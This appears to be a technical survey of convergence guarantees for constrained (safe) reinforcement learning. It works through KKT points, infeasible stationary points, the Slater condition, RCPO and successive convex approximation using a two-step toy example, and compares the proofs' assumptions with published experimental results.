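# What convergence proofs guarantee about safety in nonconvex policy training

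## Constrained policy training, stationary points and constraint satisfaction

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by letting it act and adjusting it towards higher reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, called the cost, that has to stay low, such as the number of times a robot falls. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below a threshold. Many algorithms for training a policy in a CMDP come with a convergence proof, which is often why they are called provably safe.

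A convergence proof shows that the policies produced during training approach a point with some stated mathematical property. That property doesn't always include obeying the cost limit. Some proofs guarantee this only for an average over many policies, or only under a condition that nobody has checked.

### The constrained problem

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build a CMDP from states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function r and one or more cost functions c. At each time t the policy sees a state s_t and picks an action a_t, and the environment returns a reward and a cost. A discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. Adding up over an episode and averaging over chance gives two numbers for every policy π, the reward return and the cost return:

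J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_C(π) = E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ]

The task is to maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the threshold. A policy that meets the inequality is feasible. The inequality limits an average over episodes, so a single episode may still exceed d.

Training adjusts a vector of parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, so it searches only the policies that some setting of θ can express. These policies make up the policy class, and the returns become functions J_R(θ) and J_C(θ). In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call a class complete if it contains every stochastic policy and restricted if it may not. A restricted class can lack the best policy and may contain no feasible policy. Kushwaha and colleagues assume that a feasible policy exists.

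### The two-step example

An episode has two steps, and the policy takes action 0 or action 1 at each. It does not observe the current step or its previous action, so it takes action 1 with the same probability p each time, independently, and p is its only parameter. Reward is the fraction of actions that are 0. Cost is 0 if both actions are 1, 0.4 if both are 0, and 1 if they differ, so mixing the actions is the most dangerous. The cost threshold d is 0.2, and there is no discounting.

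Both actions are 1 with probability p², both are 0 with probability (1 − p)², and they differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Hence

J_C(p) = 0.4(1 − p)² + 2p(1 − p) = 0.4 + 1.2p − 1.6p²

J_R(p) = 1 − p

The constraint J_C(p) ≤ 0.2 rearranges to 1.6p² − 1.2p − 0.2 ≥ 0. The quadratic has roots −0.140 and 0.890. Only the second is a possible probability, so the feasible policies are those with p at least 0.890.

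| p | Reward J_R | Cost J_C | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | no |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | no |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 | no |
| 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.2 | yes, exactly at the threshold |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Cost rises before it falls. A policy that starts near p = 0 has to become more dangerous before it can become safe.

### Why both returns are nonconvex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and concave if the line never goes above it. If J_R were concave in θ and J_C convex, every local optimum would be global. In policy training, J_R is generally not concave and J_C is generally not convex, for two separate reasons.

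The first is that an outcome usually takes several actions in a row, so its probability is a product of the probabilities of those actions. Agarwal and colleagues prove nonconcavity with a chain of two decisions, where the policy collects a payoff only if it makes the right move twice. A policy that makes each right move with probability 3/4 earns 9/16 of the payoff on average, and one with probability 1/4 earns 1/16. The policy halfway between them earns 1/4, which is less than their average of 5/16, so the function is not concave. If the same payoff is treated as a cost, convexity fails as well. Two policies that make the right moves with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, in opposite orders, each have an expected cost of 3/16, but the policy halfway between them has an expected cost of 1/4. The term −1.6p² in the two-step example comes from products of this kind.

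The second reason is the map from parameters to probabilities. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with a single decision and three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, so any curvature has to come from the softmax function, which turns unbounded parameters into probabilities. Two parameter settings give expected rewards of 0.667 and 0.518, with an average of 0.5923, while the setting halfway between them gives 0.5917. If the expected reward were concave in the parameters, the halfway value would be at least the average. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) distinguishes nonconvexity due to the parametrisation from nonconvexity of the return itself. As an example of the first kind, it gives a model with output θ²x, which has zero gradient at θ = 0 even when a change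 in the output would reduce the loss.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, despite nonconvexity, projected gradient ascent gets arbitrarily close to the global optimum if there is no constraint, the policy class is complete, and the starting states cover those an optimal policy visits. For the constrained problem, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that both returns are linear in the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. However, gradient training updates the policy parameters θ rather than the occupancy measure, and they do not claim global convergence for an arbitrary nonconvex policy class.

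### KKT points

With global optima out of reach, proofs aim lower. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, remark that almost all numerical algorithms for nonconvex problems can guarantee only a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) solution. For the constrained problem above, θ is a KKT point if there is a number λ, the multiplier, such that

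1. ∇J_R(θ) = λ∇J_C(θ) (stationarity)
2. J_C(θ) ≤ d (feasibility)
3. λ ≥ 0 (the multiplier is nonnegative)
4. λ(J_C(θ) − d) = 0 (complementary slackness)

Stationarity means that no small step raises reward to first order while leaving cost unchanged to first order. If λ is also nonnegative, any small step that raises reward to first order also raises cost. Under complementary slackness, λ can be positive only when the policy's cost equals the threshold. If a parameter is bounded, as p is, each bound is another constraint with its own multiplier.

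Feasibility, one of the KKT conditions, is the safety constraint itself, so an exact KKT point satisfies the constraint by definition. A theorem is needed only to show that training reaches such a point.

A limit can satisfy the safety constraint even if it violates the sign condition λ ≥ 0. Fan and colleagues analyse an algorithm that pushes the policy towards the constraint threshold from both sides. They prove, for exact gradients and under regularity assumptions, that if the parameters converge, the limit lies on the threshold and satisfies the stationarity condition. They show λ ≥ 0 only for limits that are also local maxima of reward among feasible policies. If λ is negative, the limit is still feasible, but a small step could raise reward and cut cost at once because the reward and cost gradients point in opposite directions.

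A local optimum is guaranteed to be a KKT point only if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition called a constraint qualification. Without one, the optimum is guaranteed only to satisfy the weaker Fritz John conditions, in which the objective's gradient may have zero weight.

In the two-step example, the derivative of J_R is −1 and the derivative of J_C is 1.2 − 3.2p. For p strictly between 0 and 1, stationarity can't hold with λ = 0 because the derivative of J_R is nonzero. So λ is positive, and complementary slackness requires J_C = 0.2, which gives p = 0.890. The cost derivative at that point is −1.649, so λ = 1/1.649 = 0.606. Neither endpoint is a KKT point, because p = 0 is infeasible, and at p = 1 the constraint is slack and lowering p would increase reward. The only KKT point is therefore p = 0.890, with a reward of 0.110. It is also the best feasible policy in the class, because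 reward falls steadily as p rises. The multiplier gives the rate at which the best reward changes with the threshold, so raising the threshold by 0.01 would increase reward by about 0.006.

### Approximate KKT points

Finite training satisfies the conditions only up to some tolerance ε. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) states four requirements, where g(θ) is the amount by which the constrained cost exceeds its threshold. The gradient of the Lagrangian (negative reward plus λ times g) must have length at most ε, the violation max(g, 0) must be at most ε, λ must be nonnegative, and λ times the violation must be at most ε.

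Feasibility now means J_C ≤ d + ε. In the two-step example with ε = 0.01, the policy p = 0.884 qualifies, with a cost of 0.21. With ε = 0.1, p = 0.826 qualifies, although its cost of 0.3 is 50% above the threshold. With ε = 0.2, even p = 0 qualifies, with λ = 0 and a suitable multiplier on the bound p ≥ 0, although its cost is twice the threshold. Knowing that a policy is an approximate KKT point therefore tells us little about its safety unless we compare ε with d.

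The last requirement is looser than exact slackness. It multiplies λ by the violation, which is zero for every feasible policy, whereas exact slackness multiplies λ by the signed difference J_C − d. As a result, p = 0.95 with λ = 0.543 meets all four requirements with ε = 0 but is not a KKT point. Its cost is 0.096 and its reward is 0.05. The looser requirement reduces reward but doesn't cause a constraint violation.

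The proven limits on the number of iterations grow quickly as the tolerance ε shrinks. Belouadah and colleagues bound the number of iterations by a multiple of 1/ε⁶. Li and colleagues, who train an image classifier under constraints on its older abilities, bound it by a multiple of 1/ε⁷. Cutting ε tenfold multiplies the first bound by a million and the second by ten million. These are upper bounds, so actual training may take far fewer iterations.

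### Infeasible stationary points

Nonconvex training that "converges to a stationary point" can still end in a performance failure or a safety failure. In a performance failure, it settles at a poor local optimum of reward, where the policy is feasible but earns less than another feasible policy far away. In a safety failure, it settles at a local minimum of cost above the threshold, where the policy is too dangerous and every nearby policy is at least as dangerous.

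Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Inexact First-Order Method for Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, define the second case precisely. They sum all constraint violations into one function and call a point an infeasible stationary point if it is stationary for that function while the total violation is still positive. Feasible points may exist elsewhere, but no small step from such a point reduces the violation to first order. They guarantee only that their algorithm either finds a solution of the constrained problem or ends at an infeasible stationary point.

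In the two-step example p = 0 is such a point. Its cost is 0.4, and the cost derivative there is +1.2, so any increase in p makes matters worse, while p cannot go lower. A method that does nothing except reduce cost slides down to p = 0 from every start below 0.375. Reward pulls the same way, since p = 0 earns the maximum reward of 1. (The peak at p = 0.375 also counts as an infeasible stationary point, because the derivative vanishes there, but the slightest disturbance dislodges a policy from a peak.)

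Proofs often rule out this danger by assumption. Li and colleagues assume a constant δ > 0 such that, for a single constraint, the norm of the cost gradient is at least δ at every violating point that training visits. Without this assumption, they explain, an iterate could reach an infeasible point where the cost gradient is zero and "get trapped at this location forever". They also propose a network design that may increase δ. Fan and colleagues assume a positive lower bound on the gradient over the whole region containing their iterates.

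The two-step example breaks such an assumption at p = 0.375. The failure at p = 0 is easier to miss because the gradient there is 1.2, and it is the edge of the interval that traps training. If p is instead a sigmoid of an unbounded parameter θ, as it would be in a neural network, the edge moves to minus infinity and the gradient with respect to θ becomes (1.2 − 3.2p)p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. Training then drifts forever towards a policy with twice the permitted cost.

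It is hard to say how often this happens in real training. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports an audit of two CMDP solvers on simulated robots, with a cost of 1 for each fall. Both solvers met the budget on Half-Cheetah, where staying safe is easy. Both failed on the four-legged Ant and Go1, where the cost settled at up to 19 times the budget. Infeasible stationary points would explain this, but so would a badly adjusted multiplier or a policy class with no feasible policy, and the reported costs are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They do show that training outside toy problems can converge to a policy that violates the constraint.

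### The Slater condition

Many theorems assume the Slater condition, which requires that some policy satisfy the constraint with room to spare. *LOCU* (2026) assumes that such a policy exists within the policy class under consideration and calls the condition standard in constrained policy optimisation. Belouadah and colleagues state it with an explicit margin ξ > 0. The restriction to the class matters because training cannot find a safe policy that the network cannot express.

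In a convex problem, the Slater condition rules out infeasible stationary points. Every stationary point of a convex cost is a global minimum, and the global minimum lies below the threshold because the strictly feasible policy does. This argument fails without convexity. The two-step example satisfies the Slater condition with the largest margin that nonnegative costs allow, since p = 1 has cost 0 and the threshold is 0.2, but it still has the trap at p = 0. The condition establishes that a safe policy exists, but training may never find it from some starting points.

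*Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) treats stationarity and constraint satisfaction separately. Its convergence theorem assumes a Slater condition. For runs that start from an infeasible policy, it also assumes that every stationary point of the violation problem is feasible.

### Five questions for a convergence theorem

Whether a theorem supports a claim of safety depends on its answers to these questions:

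1. Which constraint does it cover, the true cost return or an approximation to it?
2. Which policy satisfies that constraint: the last iterate, one drawn at random from the run, or some mixture?
3. At what time does the guarantee hold, throughout training or only at the end or in the limit?
4. With what tolerance?
5. Under which assumptions, and can anyone check them before training?

Published results differ in which constraint they cover, which iterates they apply to, whether they ensure safety during training, and how much violation they allow. Belouadah and colleagues prove convergence for a surrogate constraint, but their working algorithm replaces it with a clipped estimate from the previous policy's data. Li and colleagues bound the expected violation of an iterate picked uniformly at random from the run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on a method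 that keeps every iterate feasible if the first one is and the step sizes are suitable, whereas Yu and colleagues state that their algorithm does not ensure safety during training. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) compare allowing a violation of ε with allowing none. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the number of learning episodes is larger by a factor of H²/ζ² when no violation is allowed, where H is the episode length and ζ is the Slater margin.

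*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to fly a quadrotor around obstacles in a simulator, and its abstract reports a proof that training "converges to feasible policy under mild assumptions". The constrained value is a smooth approximation to the worst moments of the simulated flights, and it must not exceed a threshold of 0.35. The theorem guarantees that, for any tolerance and any point in training, some later iterate will exceed the threshold by no more than that tolerance, if at all. It doesn't identify that iterate or limit how long it takes to appear, and other iterates, including the last, may exceed the threshold by more. The guarantee is still useful because a developer can measure the value during training and keep a policy that passes.

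The assumptions are harder to accept as mild. The parameters must stay in a bounded region, and the norm of the cost gradient must stay above a positive minimum wherever the cost is near or above the threshold. Together these assumptions rule out infeasible stationary points, including those at infinity. The theorem also requires the multiplier's step size to shrink to zero relative to the policy's. In the experiments, however, the multiplier's learning rate was 0.05, 100 times the policy's 0.0005. Tan and colleagues say they chose practical settings for a finite training budget.

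The resulting policy reached its goal in all 10,240 held-out scenarios and collided in 0.44 per cent of them. Its average constraint cost per flight was 0.571, above the threshold of 0.35, though these flights were twice as long as those in training and all had obstructed routes.

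## Reward Constrained Policy Optimization: feasibility as an assumption

The quadrotor proof rules out infeasible stationary points through a lower bound on a gradient. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) rules them out more directly, by assuming that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Its algorithm, RCPO, is a primal-dual method, meaning that it updates the policy and the multiplier together. The paper states that RCPO converges almost surely, "under mild assumptions, to a constraint satisfying solution".

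### Two updates at different speeds

RCPO works with the Lagrangian, which charges the policy λ for each unit of cost above the threshold:

L(λ, θ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d)

The aim is a saddle point, where no small change in θ raises L and no change in λ lowers it. Training takes gradient steps in both variables, with k counting the updates:

θ ← Γ_θ[ θ + η₂(k) ∇_θ L(λ, θ) ]

λ ← Γ_λ[ λ + η₁(k) (J_C(θ) − d) ]

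The first line moves the policy in the direction that increases reward minus penalty. The second raises λ while the cost is above the threshold and lowers it while the cost is below. The projections Γ_θ and Γ_λ move any value outside its permitted range to the nearest point inside. The permitted range is a bounded box for θ and 0 to a cap, λ_max, for λ.

The step sizes have to meet three conditions. Each sequence sums to infinity, so neither variable gets stuck merely because its steps have shrunk. The squares have a finite sum, which lets the noise in the gradient estimates average out. Finally, η₁/η₂ tends to zero, so the policy moves increasingly fast relative to the multiplier λ. In the limit, the policy settles before λ changes noticeably.

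### From convergence to feasibility

Theorem 1 guarantees only that the pair (θ, λ) almost surely converges to a fixed point if the step sizes meet these conditions, the noise is bounded and the iterates stay bounded. The proof first holds λ fixed and shows that the policy update tracks a differential equation, the continuous-time form of projected gradient ascent on L. It then lets λ vary, with the policy always at θ(λ), the point it converges to when λ is fixed at that value.

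The notation θ(λ) implies that each multiplier leads to one policy. In the two-step example with λ = 1, the gradient of L with respect to p is 3.2p − 2.2. Policies that start below p = 0.6875 go to p = 0 and those that start above it go to p = 1, so the same multiplier can lead to two policies.

The fixed point may also be unsafe. The multiplier stops changing when the cost equals the threshold, or when λ is 0 and the cost is below the threshold. But it also stops changing when λ is at λ_max and the cost is above the threshold, because the projection cancels every further increase.

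Lemma 1 excludes that outcome. It adds the assumptions that values are bounded (Assumption 1) and that every local minimum of J_C is feasible (Assumption 2), and it removes the cap by setting λ_max to infinity. The short proof cites a result by Lee and colleagues that gradient descent almost surely avoids saddle points and ends at local minima, which are feasible by Assumption 2.

The reasoning in between is roughly as follows. If the policy settled at a cost above the threshold, λ would rise at every update and, since the step sizes sum to infinity, grow without limit. Reward would count for less and less in L, until the policy update was in effect plain descent on the cost. That descent would end at a local minimum, which is feasible by Assumption 2, contradicting the premise that the cost stays above the threshold. However, Theorem 1 requires bounded iterates, while Lemma 1 removes the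 cap that kept λ bounded, and the proof does not separately show that λ stays finite.

### The version with a critic

Theorem 2 covers the algorithm that Tessler and colleagues recommend. Many policy gradient methods train a critic, a second network whose predictions of future reward make the gradient estimates less noisy. A critic can learn a discounted sum step by step, but some constraints, such as a limit on average torque, don't have that form. RCPO therefore trains the policy and critic on the discounted sum of a penalised reward, r − λc, and updates λ using the original constraint. In a grid world where a rover has to reach a goal without hitting rocks, RCPO learned faster and with less variance than a Lagrangian method that estimated everything from whole episodes.

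Using the discounted penalty as a guide requires a separate assumption that every local minimum of the penalty satisfies the original constraint. The proof then adds a third, even faster timescale for the critic and otherwise follows the same steps.

Tessler and colleagues give the example of a robot with a torque limit. A policy that applies no torque is feasible and minimises both the guide and the true cost. They say this is enough if gradient descent can reach such a policy from any θ. The argument depends entirely on that condition, because the existence of a safe policy doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach it.

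### Why "minimal"

Tessler and colleagues call Assumption 2 "the minimal requirement" for a gradient algorithm to reach a feasible solution under a general constraint. A gradient method descends until it reaches a stationary point, so it could get stuck at an infeasible local minimum. Convexity would be a stronger assumption and might also guarantee reaching the optimum, but they point out that constraints in practice are not convex.

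Assumption 2 is indeed much weaker than convexity. It is also very close to the conclusion. Once reward has dropped out of L, the lemma amounts to the claim that descent on the cost ends somewhere safe, and the assumption is that every place where descent can end is safe. For a neural network, nobody can list the local minima of the cost before training. (Yu and colleagues make a similar assumption for runs that start from an unsafe policy.)

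The assumption can be proved in some settings. Agarwal and colleagues' result on unconstrained training applies to cost as well as reward, so descent on the cost gets close to its global minimum when the policy class is complete and the starting states are well spread. If a strictly feasible policy exists, that minimum is safe. The result doesn't cover the two-step example because its policy class is restricted to policies that use the same p at both steps.

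The choice of cost function also affects which local optima exist. In *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, Spooner and Savani (2020) compare two risk measures used in finance on a small problem with two policy parameters. The variance of the return has local optima at three deterministic policies. The lower partial moment, which counts only shortfalls below a target, has a single optimum at the correct solution. They say this doesn't prove the general case, but it suggests that a developer can sometimes remove bad minima by choosing a different risk measure.

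Later papers often omit the condition when they describe the guarantee. Spooner and Savani, who build on RCPO, credit it with "provable convergence guarantees under standard assumptions". In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) criticise Lagrangian methods for unsafe policies during training, but write that safety "is ensured when the policy converges asymptotically". Convergence doesn't ensure safety without something like Assumption 2.

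### The two-step example from p = 0

Start the two-step example at p = 0 with λ = 0. The gradient of L with respect to p is

−1 − λ(1.2 − 3.2p)

and at p = 0 it equals −1 − 1.2λ. This is negative for every λ ≥ 0, so each update tries to lower p and the projection puts it back at 0. The cost stays at 0.4, which is 0.2 above the threshold, and λ therefore rises by 0.2η₁(k) at every update. With η₁(k) = 1/k, which the theorem permits, λ reaches about 1.5 after a thousand updates and 2.9 after a million. It grows slowly, but without bound.

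| λ | Gradient at p = 0 | Policies that move towards p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | none |
| 1 | −2.2 | p above 0.688 |
| 10 | −13 | p above 0.406 |
| 100 | −121 | p above 0.378 |

A larger multiplier pushes the policy harder against the bound, because near p = 0 lowering p both raises the reward and reduces the penalty. It helps only policies with p already above 0.375, where the cost peaks.

Starting from a safe policy does not guarantee safety either. At λ = 0 the gradient is −1 for every p. The theory requires the policy to move much faster than the multiplier. When it does, even a policy that starts at p = 1 passes the KKT point at 0.890, which is unstable under these updates, and reaches p = 0 before λ has grown enough to stop it.

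None of this contradicts Lemma 1, since p = 0 is an infeasible local minimum and Assumption 2 therefore fails. The failure is easy to overlook in the sigmoid version of the example, where θ is unbounded and training drifts towards p = 0 without reaching it. There the cost keeps falling in both directions from its peak, so it has no local minimum on the real line, and "every local minimum is feasible" is vacuously true. The problem reappears when RCPO projects θ onto a box. If the box runs from −5 to 5, the cost has a local minimum of 0.408 at θ = −5. A check of Assumption 2 must therefore include the edges of the box.

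### What a finite cap changes

With a finite λ_max, the run from p = 0 converges, as Theorem 1 predicts. The multiplier rises to the cap and stops, and the policy stays at twice the permitted cost. In one respect this is worse than divergence, because a developer who saw λ rising endlessly would at least have a warning. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that if Assumption 2 fails, the constraint is only a regularising term, and λ_max sets its maximum strength.

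A cap on λ can cause a violation even where Assumption 2 holds. In a one-step version of the example, action 0 has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.4, and action 1 has a reward and cost of 0. If p is the probability of action 1, the expected cost is 0.4(1 − p). Its only local minimum is at p = 1, which is safe, so Assumption 2 holds. The gradient of L with respect to p is −1 + 0.4λ, so the policy moves towards safety only when λ exceeds 2.5. With a cap of 2, training ends at p = 0, where the cost of 0.4 violates the constraint.

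In practice, developers may choose the cap on the multiplier for reasons unrelated to feasibility. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a multiplier while an already trained model is in use. Its rule for choosing the cap protects reward, because it takes the largest tested value up to which the average return stays above 75% of the return without a penalty. The resulting cap is 1 in one environment and 30 in another. The average multiplier peaked at less than half the cap on the training tasks, so the cap was probably not the limiting factor there.

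The cap also weakens a result from the previous section. Belouadah and colleagues restrict λ to a range from 0 to λ_max and apply a general minimax theorem to get an approximately stationary point. They call this an approximate KKT point with a violation of at most ε, but no step in their derivation bounds the violation. The two-step example with a sigmoid shows why a bound is needed. Its returns are smooth and it satisfies the Slater condition, yet at very negative θ the gradient of the Lagrangian is close to zero while the violation is close to 0.2. Their additional penalty term doesn't change this, because its gradient is a bounded multiple of the cost gradient and so goes to zero with it.

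### Six robots with a torque limit

Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with average torque limited to 25%. They compared it with training with fixed multipliers, including λ = 0, which removes the constraint from training.

| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Torque at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24% | 72.7 | 30.4% | 94.4 |
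| Walker2d | 25.2% | 591.6 | 24.6% | 3364.1 |
| Hopper | 26% | 1138.5 | 31.5% | 2610.7 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606.1 | 28.6% | 617.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.7% | 1547.1 | 37.8% | 2989.5 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1031.5 | 36.7% | 1313.1 |

RCPO exceeded the torque limit on three of the six robots, by at most 1.7 percentage points, and Tessler and colleagues describe the solutions as feasible or near feasible. The method was still useful, since it reduced torque well below the unconstrained level on most robots. On Walker2d, however, training without any constraint met the limit and earned more than five times the reward, while RCPO narrowly missed the limit.

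The runs with fixed multipliers show that a heavier penalty doesn't always lower the cost. On Humanoid, λ = 100 led to 30.5% torque, more than with no penalty. An infeasible local minimum could explain this, but so could noise between runs.

The experiments also depart from the theorem's conditions. The multiplier's learning rate started at 0.0000005 and shrank by one billionth of its value with each update, to avoid oscillations. The proof needs the step sizes to have an infinite sum, but steps that shrink geometrically have a finite one. The difference hardly matters over a run of a million samples because the rate is practically constant, but a constant rate doesn't satisfy the theorem either.

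### Lagrangian training in practice

Recent experiments have tested the same multiplier update on more tasks, usually with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits for each and ten random seeds. Over the last 5% of training, the average cost was above the limit in 4 of the 16 combinations of task and limit. Results varied widely between seeds, so individual runs can break the limit even when the average meets it. They describe Lagrangian methods as "not strict constraint enforcers by design".

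Belouadah and colleagues found much the same. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier ended above the cost limit of 25 on four of nine tasks, with costs between 25.5 and 30.5. Violations lasted between 5 and 26 epochs on average, depending on the task, and each epoch was 20,000 steps. Their method, which strengthens the correction as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, recovered in 2 to 8 epochs.

The delay comes from the update rule. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) explains that the classic update is what control engineers call integral control, in which the multiplier is a running total of past violations. When the cost first rises above the threshold, the total is still small, so the penalty is weak. By the time the policy is safe again, the total is large and takes time to fall, so the policy becomes too cautious. As a result, the cost swings above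 and below the threshold. To reduce these swings, the paper proposes PID control, which adds terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is changing.

In the experiments by Spoor and colleagues, PID updates ended above the limit in 7 of 16 settings, more often than the classic rule. They tried only one PID configuration, with the rate-of-change term switched off, so better tuning might reverse the order. Work on stabilising the multiplier continues. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a broadly recognised challenge even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and treats the classic and PID updates as special cases of its method. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement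 Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports steadier multipliers after adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian.

The initial multiplier and its learning rate also matter. *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the widely used safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that setting either too high may reduce reward and setting either too low may lead to constraint violations. Finding a good fixed multiplier is no easier. Spoor and colleagues trained with 25 different values per task, and the best one varied with both the task and the cost limit. Automatic updates matched the best fixed value on two of four navigation tasks and beat it on the other two, which supports using them.

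All these refinements change how the multiplier moves, but at p = 0 in the two-step example, the gradient is negative for every nonnegative multiplier, so the policy would stay there even if the multiplier were perfectly damped. Training logs can help distinguish this problem from oscillation. In an oscillating run, the cost and the multiplier rise and fall in turn. If the multiplier keeps climbing while the cost stays flat above the threshold, the policy is probably at an infeasible local minimum, or the policy class contains no feasible policy, and tuning the multiplier will not help.

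## Successive convex approximation: convergence to a KKT point from a safe start

RCPO reaches a feasible policy only if every local minimum of the cost is feasible. Yu and colleagues avoid this condition by starting training from a policy that is already feasible. At each iteration, their algorithm replaces the nonconvex problem with a convex one that resembles it near the current policy, solves the convex problem and moves part of the way towards the solution. This is called successive convex approximation. The algorithm and most of the proof come from Liu, Lau and Kananian's *Stochastic Successive Convex Approximation for Non-Convex Constrained Stochastic Optimization* (2018), which applies them to wireless networks.

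Successive convex approximation has no running Lagrange multiplier to tune. Yu and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods that restrict the multiplier to a fixed range, as RCPO does, may converge to a point that isn't stationary for the constrained problem.

### The convex subproblem and its fallback

At update k, the algorithm runs the current policy θ_k and estimates its two returns, Ĵ_R and Ĵ_C, and their gradients, ĝ_R and ĝ_C. From these it builds a quadratic surrogate for the negative reward and another for the cost:

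F_k(θ) = −Ĵ_R − ĝ_R · (θ − θ_k) + τ‖θ − θ_k‖²

C_k(θ) = Ĵ_C + ĝ_C · (θ − θ_k) + τ‖θ − θ_k‖²

The first two terms are a straight-line approximation. The last term, with any τ > 0, bends the line into a convex bowl. Estimates from a single episode are noisy, so the algorithm averages each surrogate with its predecessors:

C̄_k = (1 − ρ_k) C̄_{k−1} + ρ_k C_k

and does the same for F̄_k. It then solves the subproblem

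minimise F̄_k(θ) subject to C̄_k(θ) ≤ d

Sometimes no θ satisfies this constraint, even though the original problem has feasible policies. The algorithm then ignores reward and solves a fallback problem that makes the violation α as small as possible:

minimise α subject to C̄_k(θ) ≤ d + α

Whichever problem supplied the solution θ̄_k, the policy moves a fraction η_k of the way towards it:

θ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k) θ_k + η_k θ̄_k

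The surrogate may underestimate the true cost, so a policy that satisfies the subproblem's constraint can still violate the real one. *Beyond Relaxation and Newton-Raphson* (2016), which applies successive convex approximation to electricity grids, uses surrogates that never underestimate the constraint functions, so if the starting point is feasible, every later iterate is too. Liu, Lau and Kananian point out that this protection fails when the constraint has to be estimated from random samples, as it does in reinforcement learning.

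### Theorem 4 and its conditions

The main result of Yu and colleagues, Theorem 4, assumes the following:

1. The parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, and rewards and costs are bounded.
2. The sampled returns and their derivatives change at a limited rate as θ changes.
3. The step sizes η_k and ρ_k each have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, η_k decreases, and η_k/ρ_k tends to zero. The policy therefore moves more and more slowly relative to the averages.
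4. The first step η_0 is small enough.
5. Either the starting policy is feasible, or Assumption 3 holds. Assumption 3 requires every stationary point of the violation problem (minimise α subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d + α) to be feasible.
6. Some subsequence of the policies converges to a limit θ*.
7. The surrogate cost has a limit Ĉ along that subsequence, and some θ satisfies Ĉ(θ) < d. This is a Slater condition on the limiting surrogate.

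Under these conditions θ* is almost surely a stationary point of the original problem, and the proof shows that it satisfies the KKT conditions.

A convergent subsequence always exists, because every sequence in a closed and bounded set has one. But different subsequences of the same run can have different limits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy converges.

An intermediate step of the proof is more useful for safety than the theorem itself. It shows that, with probability one, the upper limit of J_C(θ_k) is at most d. This bound applies to the true expected cost of every late policy, including the last iterate, so any violation shrinks to zero as training continues. But the theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the violation after any finite number of updates.

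The Slater condition here requires the limiting surrogate at θ* to fall below the threshold d somewhere, whereas the usual one requires a strictly safe policy somewhere in the class. Near θ*, this surrogate is the sum of a linear term and a bowl-shaped term. If the cost at θ* equals d and θ* is not at the edge of its permitted range, the surrogate falls below d exactly when the cost gradient at θ* is nonzero. The condition is therefore a constraint qualification at θ*, which is unknown before training. *Constrained Stochastic Recursive Momentum Successive Convex Approximation* (2024) warns that one can't just assume a Slater point for the subproblems, because they depend on the iterates. It also shows that, for its own variant, some iterate among the first 1/ε^1.5, up to logarithmic factors, is an approximate KKT point, so a tenfold smaller tolerance needs about 32 times as many updates.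 Yu and colleagues need the Slater condition only to prove the KKT property, and the limit on the cost holds without it.

The start condition is easy to miss. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues report convergence to a stationary point but mention neither a feasible start nor Assumption 3.

### Why a feasible start helps

In the proof by Liu, Lau and Kananian, a safe start helps keep the policy from getting stuck at an infeasible stationary point. Let v be the smallest violation at any such point. If a policy starts with no violation, its violation would have to rise to v before it could get stuck, and the proof shows that it stays below v/4 throughout. Early in training, when the surrogates are still inaccurate, small steps keep the violation below this bound. Once the surrogates are accurate, each update reduces any violation above a small level ε, and no update can raise a violation from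 below ε to above 2ε.

In the two-step example, v is 0.2, the violation at p = 0. By the argument, the cost of a run with a feasible start therefore stays below 0.25, which means p stays above 0.859. Yu and colleagues warn that policies can still violate the constraint during training.

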